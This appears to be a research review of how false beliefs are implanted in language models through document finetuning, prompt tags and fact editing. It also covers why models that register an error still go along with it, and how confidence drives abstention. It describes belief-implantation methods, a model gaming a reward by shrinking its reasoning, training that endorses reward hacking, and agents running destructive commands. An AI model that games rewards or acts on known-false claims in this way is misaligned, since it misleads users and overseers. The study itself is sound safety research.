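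Arguing with the trained models didn't help much either. A second model pointed out contradictions over four turns, and the trained models often tried to persuade it with supporting details from the documents. Letting a reasoning model with 32 billion weights think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. When reasoning about baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

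Smith and colleagues caution that a belief implanted with documents, like any other apparent belief, could still be a role the model is playing or could depend on context. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. They told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it gave the false answer to direct questions. It mostly stopped when they also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, or when a false answer would do someone real harm. The trained model kept to its subtle false claims, and to those about events before the cutoff, much more often than the pretending model did, even though it too had been built to avoid causing harm. So if the Sydney error were of this kind, raising the stakes of the visa application would probably not make the model answer Canberra.

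### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Under an inverse-cube law it would be an eighth as strong, and the change would disrupt much other physics. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes about 12 years to orbit it. The square law predicts this, because it makes the time for a circular orbit proportional to distance to the power of 1.5. Under the cube law, the time would be proportional to distance squared, and Jupiter would take 27 years. A model trained on text about the planets has therefore learned many facts that contradict the cube law, even if the text never mentions that law.

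The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the belief even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the cube law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

This is a know-act gap produced under controlled conditions. A physics problem calls for a formula and gives the model no reason to question the one it recalls, while a request for criticism directs the model's attention to the formula itself.

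The Kansas model suggests that a model asked to find a mistake will not simply pick out whatever looks most prominent. The researchers told it that another model with false beliefs had written its earlier answer, and asked what was wrong with the answer. It raised a confused objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed. Trained models typically missed the implanted falsehood in all but the least plausible cases, so asking a model to criticise an answer works only when it has retained the knowledge to do so.

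Models were sometimes better at spotting the falsehood when told that a different model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves. They also identified the egregious claims as false when shown full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was real. The gravity case is fairly hopeful for developers because the correction is available, and the difficulty is getting the model to use it before it calculates.

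### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues also applied ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, to the implanted claims. In both the prompted and the trained models, the probes mostly labelled the false claims true and the corresponding facts false, except for the most egregious claims. But the prompted models abandoned the same claims as soon as they were told to answer from what they believed. A "true" label therefore doesn't show that a model can no longer recognise the falsehood. It may only reflect the premise the model is currently using to answer.

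In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They included the implanted true claims so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic training. They then trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe still picked out the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but it missed every false claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

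The probe's ability to distinguish the claims does not establish that the model disbelieves them. The probe relied partly on a signal for hypothetical scenarios, which might reflect some doubt. But it also relied on a signal for how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. That second signal could separate the claims even if the model fully accepted them.

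### Making a model believe what its prompt contains

Document training needs a new run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) therefore tried to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They finetuned a model with 8 billion weights on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim and never name the prompt as its source, including in the model's written reasoning.

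On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a tagged claim at all, it usually attributed the claim to its prompt rather than asserting it as its own. Training largely removed this attribution.

The resulting beliefs were less firm than those from training on one claim at a time. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger told the models twice that reliable sources contradicted them. The original model maintained the false claim in 0.6% of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47%, while models trained on a single claim maintained it more often. The tag-trained model's belief rate was also lower when the claims came from public datasets, at about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model with 27 billion weights acted on tagged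 claims about 90% of the time, but it seems to have been mostly following the tag, because at most 20% of its responses acted on the claim without citing the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the response treated the claim as true and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The training raised the belief rate, and the share of conversations in which the model withstood both objections went up to 55%.

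But the reward was nearly the same as the belief rate, so a higher belief rate was no longer good evidence of belief. Before this training, a model that didn't mention the prompt might plausibly have been treating the claim as its own knowledge, but afterwards it might just have learned that mentioning the prompt loses it the reward. Earlier attempts had gone wrong in similar ways. In one, the model reduced its reasoning to almost nothing, which left it nowhere to mention the prompt, and its belief rate reached 1.0. The researchers therefore tested the final model on different kinds of questions and looked for evidence that the reward did not directly affect.

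### Counting words for falsehood

They found some with the Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations in the middle of a model into words. These activations don't directly correspond to words, but they influence the words the model produces. For each layer, the lens uses a linear map, estimated from a small set of texts, to approximate how a change in that layer's activations changes the final ones. Applying the map to an activation gives a ranking of the words that activation pushes the model towards, including words the model never writes.

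Sutradhar and Roger reasoned that a model repeating something it takes to be false would have words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" near the top of this ranking. They listed 15 such words in English and 35 in Chinese, because their model tends to use both languages internally. At each layer from 16 to 28, of 36 in total, they counted how many of the top ten words were on the list, then averaged the counts. The counts below come from the end of the tag, just after the model has processed the claim.

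| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | False claims it was not trained on | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

The original model represents the false claims as false even in texts that present them as facts, while the tag-trained model shows almost no difference between true and false claims. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave much the same result, which suggests that the lack of difference isn't just due to finetuning rearranging the activations so that a lens made for the original model could no longer read them.

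There are still reasons not to treat the count of falsity words as a direct measure of belief. Training lowered it even for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to a little over 0.3 on one set of simple falsehoods. Inside the tag it was at most 0.01. So the trained model still flagged false sentences to some extent, except where it had learned to expect facts. The count also failed to predict which claims the tag-trained model would defend, although it did so moderately well after reinforcement learning (a correlation of −0.37). And the falsity words would also disappear if the model had stopped checking tagged text for errors without coming to regard it as true.

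### Original facts after editing

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods for editing facts in a model, mostly block the original fact rather than replace it. After an edit, a model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" and almost never rank "radium" above it. The researchers looked for a single set of positions in the edited weights where setting the values to zero would reverse many different edits. They trained this set, called a mask, on 3,000 edits, favouring masks that removed few weights and left the model's other behaviour unchanged.

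In three models with up to 7 billion weights, the masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On edits not used to train the mask, the model again preferred the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. The mask contained no information about those facts, so the original answers had presumably survived elsewhere in the model.

Holmov and colleagues traced the blocking to an exaggerated signal that the edit adds at the layer it changes. In later layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, carries this signal forward so strongly that it overrides the original answer. The parts of those layers thought to store facts behave much as they did before the edit. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends on the same mechanism. This would also explain why edits rarely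 spread to related facts. Changing the capital of France to Lyon blocks one answer without changing the rest of what the model has learned about Paris.

Recovering a model's original answer doesn't require changing its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a sequence of 16 artificial input vectors to place in front of a question. Across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, these vectors restored the unedited model's top answer for 80% of edited facts that were not used to train them. A prefix of ordinary text, found by automated search, restored it for 49%.

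These results slightly overstate how much the prefix undoes the edit itself. The same kind of prefix raised the accuracy of unedited models from 36% to 55%, so it must partly help models recall facts in general. Baser and colleagues also note that recovering an answer does not prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation. Still, combined with the mask results, their findings make it unlikely that editing usually erases the fact. The edited models did not overcome the edit by themselves in either study, because someone had to supply the mask or the prefix. Neither study tested synthetic document finetuning, and a belief planted that way may be harder to reverse.

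### When the recognition has gone

A model can set aside a false claim if it still has knowledge that counts against the claim and the situation brings that knowledge into use. Claims given in a prompt usually meet both conditions. So do egregious claims learned through training on documents, if someone asks for criticism. When the claim is plausible, training on documents can leave the model unable to recognize the error. Asking the model what it really believes then won't reveal the error, even if it answers sincerely.

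The probability that the original model assigned to a claim helps predict which of these will happen. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures of implanted belief. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted the results less well.

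Whether a model can set aside a planted belief also depends on how training presents the false text. The researchers put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could easily identify the notice when asked about it, but it weakened only egregious beliefs. When the researchers instead trained models on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true, the models stopped giving the false answers once the instruction was removed. They had apparently learned the false content as part of a role they could leave. This method carries a risk, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training a model to answer against its own beliefs can make it misaligned.

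Ordinary training data can unintentionally weaken a model's ability to recognize falsehoods. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studied models that kept training on text containing repeated false statements. Their internal preference for the true version often flipped abruptly, and became harder to restore as the false preference grew stronger. Training on a false claim can also make a model worse at noticing falsehoods that nobody implanted. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%. Models trained on documents about a single false claim gave it 34%, although they remained just as confident about things that do exist.

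Even a belief that passes every test of depth may leave older associations in place. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable behaviour. The model endorsed this view and defended it in debate. They then trained it to exploit flawed programming tests. Afterwards it misbehaved more widely than a model that had never seen the documents, although learning to cheat on tests should not have made it worse in other ways if it had fully absorbed the new view. Documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did influence later training as intended, perhaps because they had no established association to overcome. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one training environment, but their results suggest that old associations can keep affecting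 a model after it has stopped expressing them.

Outside evidence can still change a model's answer when the model no longer recognizes an implanted claim as false. Slocum and colleagues gave trained models simulated web search results that described the real facts, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially, much more than after arguments or appeals to first principles. But search results supporting the false claims misled the original model about as easily, so the models were largely deferring to whatever the search returned. If the travel assistant had a deeply implanted belief about Sydney, looking up the capital before filling in the form would probably get the application to Canberra, as long as the page it found was correct.

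## Why a model that registers an error still goes along with it

The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse-cube law identified the law as false when they asked for criticism, but used it when they set a physics problem. Everyday requests can produce the same inconsistency without special training. Suppose a user writes to the travel assistant, "I'm on a deadline. Address this to the immigration office in the capital, Sydney. No extra commentary." An assistant that would correct the claim about Sydney in a chat may write a Sydney address here. Correction suppression occurs when a model goes along with a false claim inside a task, even though it corrects the same claim when it stands alone.

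### False claims inside routine tasks

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 requests that each contained a factual error. One asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car went on sale in 2012. The models received each request first alone and then with three kinds of additions: some background ("I'm a grad student"), a format (LaTeX, around 50 words) and an instruction that discouraged comment ("no disclaimers needed"). The researchers tried up to ten random combinations for each request, and another model judged whether the responses corrected the error.

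DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the car's launch date when it saw only the bare request. When the user wanted formal LaTeX prose for a literature review and nothing beyond the outline, it wrote that the car debuted in 2008. Every model went along with some false claims in context that it had corrected when they were presented alone. Qwen3.5-Plus did so least often, for 19.3% of the claims it had corrected, and GPT-5.1 most often, for 89.6%. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% in context.

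The 10.0% is the share of claims that GPT-5.1 didn't fully accept in any of the ten wordings. Chen and colleagues counted a claim as suppressed if the model fully accepted it even once, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 went along with nine out of ten requests. They also tested each claim with all the additions at once, and the rates were much lower.

| Model | Claims corrected alone | Of those, accepted in at least one wording | All claims accepted in the single test |
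|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

If a model had a 4% chance of accepting a false claim in each wording, it would have about a one-in-three chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent tries. Claude's two figures fit that pattern. The lower rate applies to a single request, and the higher rate to an assistant that receives the same false claim in many requests.

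### How much of it is obedience

When a user asks for no disclaimers, a model that goes along with an error is partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt discouraged comment, always with a limit of 50 words. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the claims when the prompt did not discourage comment and 18.3% when the user wanted no extra explanations. The rate rose to 61.0% when the user claimed to know the topic and saw no need to verify the basics, and to 90.0% when the user told the model to state the claim as fact without caveats. In that last case, the model was mostly following instructions. When an even blunter prompt told it to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, the rate fell to 38.0%, perhaps because the prompt resembled the manipulative ones that models learn to refuse.

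Obedience explains the effect of a word limit less well. Adding only a word limit to the bare request raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 1.3% to 17.7%. In a related test, Gemini accepted 39.5% of claims under a limit of 3,000 words, 29.3% under a limit of 50 words, and 14.7% with no limit, so lack of space was not the reason. A word limit may make a request look like an order for a finished document, in which a correction would be out of place.

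Better evidence comes from prompts that don't discourage comment. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed science questions from about 100 students and tested models on 1,000 that two annotators both judged unanswerable. They asked each question in three ways. The first prompt only asked for an answer. The second also told the model to say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked whether the question had such a problem.

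| Model | Asked to answer | Also invited to object | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The figures are the share of questions in which the model pointed out the flaw. For Qwen, the know-act gap is 84 percentage points, and explicit permission to object closes only about a third of it. These models are older than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. The last column may overstate how well they detect flaws, because every question in the test was flawed, and a model that always replied "yes, there is a problem" would have scored 100%.

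Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses to see what it did instead of objecting. In about 35% of them, it simply did the arithmetic. In one question, Jake took 561 club cards from a deck that held 543 and returned 111. GPT-4 answered 93, but when asked about the question itself, it pointed out that a standard deck has only 13 clubs. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. When someone who thought quenching and tempering were the same thing asked about enthalpy in metalworking, it explained enthalpy and ignored the mistake. In another 12% or so, it gave a helpful-sounding answer to a question it could otherwise recognise as incoherent.

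The same thing happens with actions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* reports that agents often agree, when asked, that a command to delete everything on a computer is dangerous, but are likely to miss such risks during a task or even run the command themselves.

### Between reading the claim and replying

To find out where the correction gets lost, Chen and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers. They used 134 claims that it corrected alone and accepted in a task. Their explanation has four steps:

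1. The model encodes the claim almost identically in both prompts. Its activations at the words of the claim had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.
2. The claim is about equally surprising in both. The researchers measured how improbable the model found the claim's words and how widely it spread its predictions. Across the 134 claims, the two prompts gave closely matching results (correlations of 0.96 and 0.90).
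3. In the early layers, the task draws attention away from the claim. At the last word of the prompt, where the reply begins, attention to the claim was about 0.6 times as strong in the task prompt as in the bare request. In later layers it was more than twice as strong.
4. The model commits to a reply in the middle layers. The activations at the last word overlapped in layers 3 to 7 and formed two distinct groups in layers 11 to 23. By the time attention returns to the claim, the model is already set on accepting it.

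Chen and colleagues conclude from the first two steps that the model knows throughout that the claim is false. But a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "2008" can only reflect the text up to that point. In most of the prompts they print, only a remark about the user comes before the claim, and the format and the instruction not to comment come after it. The encodings at "2008" would therefore be nearly identical across these prompts even in a model that had never learned when the Model S was launched. The measures of surprise have the same weakness, and they also need a comparison with true claims. If "2012" surprised the model as much as "2008" did, its surprise would not show that it had recognized the error.

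The better evidence that the model registers these errors is that it corrected all 134 when it saw the bare requests. This doesn't show whether it also registers them during the task. Applying a truth probe to the claim in both prompts, and to matching true claims, would test this more directly, with the usual doubts about what probes detect.

The third and fourth steps compare short prompts that the model corrected with longer prompts that it went along with, so the differences may come from the extra instructions rather than the choice of reply. Qwen3.5-9B did not fully accept another 157 claims under any task wording. Comparing those task prompts with the 134 would show which differences accompany suppression. It is plausible, but not yet established, that the model settles on a reply before it returns to the claim.

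A model's internal signal that something is wrong may also be unrelated to what the model does next. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A linear probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of error it had not been trained on. But among the altered problems, the probe's score did not predict which ones the model would get wrong because of the replacement (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53). The models solved only 23 to 31% of the unaltered problems, so the replacement could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a strong internal signal as a sign that the model is about to correct itself. The four models that did not reason at length before answering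 never expressed doubt.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Some know-act gaps arise because recognising a fact is easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They tested whether the models could name the cure (generation) and tell if a proposed cure was right (verification). The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability to verify it.

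Larger models show the same pattern on real facts that get little coverage. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recalling scores and judging them.

This could explain the wrong answers that Yang and Jia studied, since a model may need to have an answer in its context before it can recognise the mistake. It explains correction suppression less well. When a user writes that the Model S launched in 2008, the claim is already in the prompt, and the model only has to check it.

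Confirming a true claim doesn't always show that a model knows it, either. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new cure for the same disease, the models began to name the new cure but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder version of this with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. An assistant that agrees that Canberra is Australia's capital might therefore also agree that Sydney is, so a tester has to ask about Sydney to establish that the Sydney claim is known-false content.

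### Missed dangers in medical messages

Basu and colleagues tested for this kind of gap in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a danger such as an allergic reaction or an overdose. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a linear probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

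That figure is too large. Subtracting 45.1% from an AUROC has no clear meaning, because an AUROC is not a share of dangers detected. The researchers also searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice in the third person, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the share of dangers detected from 45.1% to 72.9%. The probe may have been picking up writing style as well as danger, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much with the text. Testing a probe only on the physician's cases would help show whether style mattered. The model still missed 39 dangers by the better count, but it is not clear how many of those it registered.

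Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the information the probe could detect. For the first method, they used a second model, Steerling-8B, because it passes information through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. For the Qwen model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, and amplified the 20 features most associated with danger. The last two methods take the difference between the average activations for flagged and missed dangers and add it to the model's activations at neighbouring layers. The table below gives the best result for each method.

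| Method | Missed dangers corrected | Flagged dangers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off danger-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying danger features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the difference at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the difference at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the named concepts did no better than interfering at random. The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with danger, but amplifying the top ones changed no answers, possibly because later layers compensated. The best steering method raised the number of flagged dangers from 65 to 80 out of 144. Searching the answers properly raised it more, because the model had flagged about 40 of the 79 "missed" dangers in other words. Some of the method's 19 corrections may therefore be only changes of phrasing. The comparison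 also leaves out the harmless cases, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the steering caused.

### Why steering did better against suppression

Chen and colleagues used nearly the same technique with more success. For 30 new false claims, they averaged the activations at the end of the bare requests and subtracted the average at the end of the task prompts. They then added the resulting direction at layer 11 while Qwen3.5-9B wrote its replies. The model corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims, all of which it had previously accepted. Instructing it to check facts gave a correction rate of 20.5%. In a smaller test with 20 claims, the model corrected 50% with the direction added and 10% with a random one.

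The steering that produced this improvement also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. The 58.2% also includes replies that expressed some doubt but went along with the claim. On a Llama model, where only outright corrections counted, the rate rose from 39.6% to 53.7%. Every test claim was false, so the results can't show whether the steered models would also have objected to true ones. With a second method, which strengthens the model's representation of the claim at the last full-attention layer, Qwen corrected fewer claims (32.8%), but its test scores did not fall.

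Even with these reservations, steering probably did work better here than in triage, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Chen and colleagues kept only claims that the model had already corrected when it saw them alone, so steering only had to elicit a reply the model could already give. Basu and colleagues had no such evidence for the dangers their model missed. Finding danger in a message with a probe does not show that any prompt would have led the model to recommend the right action.

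The directions also measured different things. Chen and colleagues paired versions of the same claim with and without a task around it, so features specific to the claim largely cancelled out. Basu and colleagues compared different patients, so their direction may reflect which dangers are easy to spot, or how the model phrased its advice, as much as any decision to speak up.

The most important difference may be the kind of change each repair required. Objecting to a claim is a general response that works for a launch date as well as a capital city. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that steering directions can change a model's task without pointing towards any particular answer, as if they carried instructions. Chen and colleagues' direction could work this way by partly cancelling the effect of "no extra commentary". But correcting a missed overdose requires different medical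 reasoning from correcting a missed drug interaction, and a single direction is unlikely to supply both.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, gives some evidence for this explanation. Liu examined failed attempts at medical exam questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly at least six times out of ten. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering the model reliably corrected them. About 88% of the direction that marked the failures overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and erasing the average difference lowered it by 3.6. Steering did work for refusal, whose direction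 barely overlapped with anything else. The link between overlap and failed steering is still tentative because Liu compared only two behaviours.

In Liu's cases, the model usually found the right answer on another attempt, so being able to reach it was evidently not enough for steering to work. Steering seems to need both an available response and a fairly separate internal control for producing it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a tiny model they trained from scratch on a number puzzle. By the end of the model's working, probes could predict whether its solution would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. None of the directions they found consistently improved its solutions, even when they optimised a direction to do so.

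### Checking before answering

Ahn and colleagues tried to make checking part of the reply. They finetuned Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers to flawed questions and its own criticisms of the same questions, each starting with a marker that labeled it as an answer or a criticism. The trained model generates a marker first, which determines whether it answers or objects. It pointed out 67.8% of the flaws without a hint, up from 10.8%, and its score on a set of difficult science questions barely changed.

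A version trained on GPT-4's responses shows the risk of excessive checking. It chose the marker for objections on about 32% of valid questions about causes and 20% of valid science questions. It usually answered anyway, but it objected to about 13% of the valid questions about causes. The trained models still ignored some impossible details, such as gears that weighed −2 kilograms.

Written reasoning can help when a model judges correctly but fails to act on that judgment. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) traced most errors in deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, to this failure. On tasks that always required a tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how much more often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly than judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a large Qwen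 model and 2.0 for the version that reasons before acting. Reasoning does not always help, however. It made little difference to GPT 5.4's recall of basketball scores, and in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems it made a small Qwen model less accurate while the probe's reading stayed the same.

The simplest precaution for the travel assistant is to check the claim outside the task. Before filling in the form, the system could ask in a separate chat whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, since models correct far more errors when they see them alone. The system would then have to use the answer to decide what to do with the form. Goel and colleagues found that merely telling a model to recheck its work whenever a probe detected an error made right answers wrong about as often as it made wrong answers right. On one Llama model, sampling several replies and keeping the one the probe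 rated least likely to be an error did better, correcting four answers and spoiling none, though those numbers are very small.

A signal that can't correct an answer may still be useful for deciding whether to withhold it. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct, and it had an AUROC of 0.610 on new medical questions. That is not much better than guessing, but the probe beat five measures of uncertainty based on the model's output and could help choose which answers to send to a doctor.

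## How confidence becomes a decision to answer or abstain

To abstain sensibly, a model needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right and a cut-off below which it won't answer. The right cut-off depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### The threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has a probability c of being correct, giving it is worth on average

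c − (1 − c)L = c(1 + L) − L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

c > L/(1 + L)

When c equals L/(1 + L), answering and abstaining have the same expected value. The table applies the rule to an answer that is 80% likely to be correct.

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Average score from answering at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
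| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A travel assistant that is 80% sure of an address should use it if a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct delivery does good, and ask the user if a mistake does nine times as much. Asking takes the user's time and patience, which lowers the confidence needed to go ahead. If a correct delivery gains 1 point, a mistake loses L points and asking loses k points, the assistant should go ahead when its confidence is above (L − k)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and k = 0.5, that threshold is 62.5%.

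The idea of penalising errors to encourage abstention is old. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow for it. Their own concern is the first row of the table. Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining and take nothing off for mistakes, so a model gets the best score by always guessing. They recommend stating the penalty in the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", with a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the same rule solved for L. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

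Rearranged, the rule allows an answer only if L is below c/(1 − c). If the assistant gives "Sydney" a 10% chance of being right, it should put it on the form only if a misdirected application would do less than a ninth as much harm as a correct one would do good. A model that followed the rule, using a confidence that reflected everything it recognised, would almost never act on a claim it registers as false. When a model does act on such a claim, either its confidence at that moment does not reflect what it recognises, or its decision does not follow its confidence.

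### When the confidence is wrong

The c in the rule is the real probability that an answer is correct, but a model has only its own estimate. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident in each answer in a batch, but only 60% of them are correct. With L = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the assistant answers. At 80% accuracy it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per answer, but it actually averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining.

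Each percentage point of overconfidence lowers the average score by (1 + L)/100, which is 0.04 points when L = 3 and 0.10 when L = 9. Overconfidence therefore does more harm when the penalty for mistakes is larger. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models scored below zero at both penalties, so this is a practical problem for strong models too. Underconfidence has a milder effect. A model that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 70% of the time will abstain when L = 3 and forgo 0.2 points per question.

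Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gets 64% of questions right, and reports 64% confidence in every answer, is perfectly calibrated, but it will answer everything when L = 1 and nothing when L = 3. To choose which answers to withhold, it must also give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If it does this but is uniformly overconfident, a developer can correct its confidence, much as Villuri and colleagues did with a small model's yes-or-no answers.

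### Offering models a way out

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models not specially trained to abstain use their confidence in this way. All four phases of the study used the same 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions. Each question had four possible answers: the correct one, a similar one, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated answer was "Golden Gate".

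In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, after correcting for overconfidence. To make this correction, they divided the model's scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which made the probabilities less extreme. If two options had scores 8.2 apart, the higher-scoring one would have a probability of 99.97%, but dividing by 4.1 would reduce this to 88%. The researchers chose 4.1 for GPT-4o using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In another prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

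The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

When GPT-4o could abstain, it got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, only about five percentage points more than when it had to answer everything. Whether abstaining improved its score depends on L, the number of points lost for a wrong answer. With L = 1, GPT-4o would have scored 0.27 points per question when it had to answer everything and 0.17 when it could abstain. Abstaining raises the score only when L is more than about 1.5. With L = 3, it would have raised the score from −0.45 to −0.10, which is still worse than abstaining on every question.

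To see how abstention depended on confidence, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ)

C is the confidence from the first phase, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and σ is the function that truth probes use to turn a number into a probability. The parameter τ describes how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. With T = 0.75 and τ = 0.01, a model that is 80% confident almost always answers. With τ = 0.2, roughly the value for GPT-4o, it abstains 44% of the time. The ideal rule has τ = 0.

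The table below shows the results for the four models. The last column gives the loss L that would make each threshold right.

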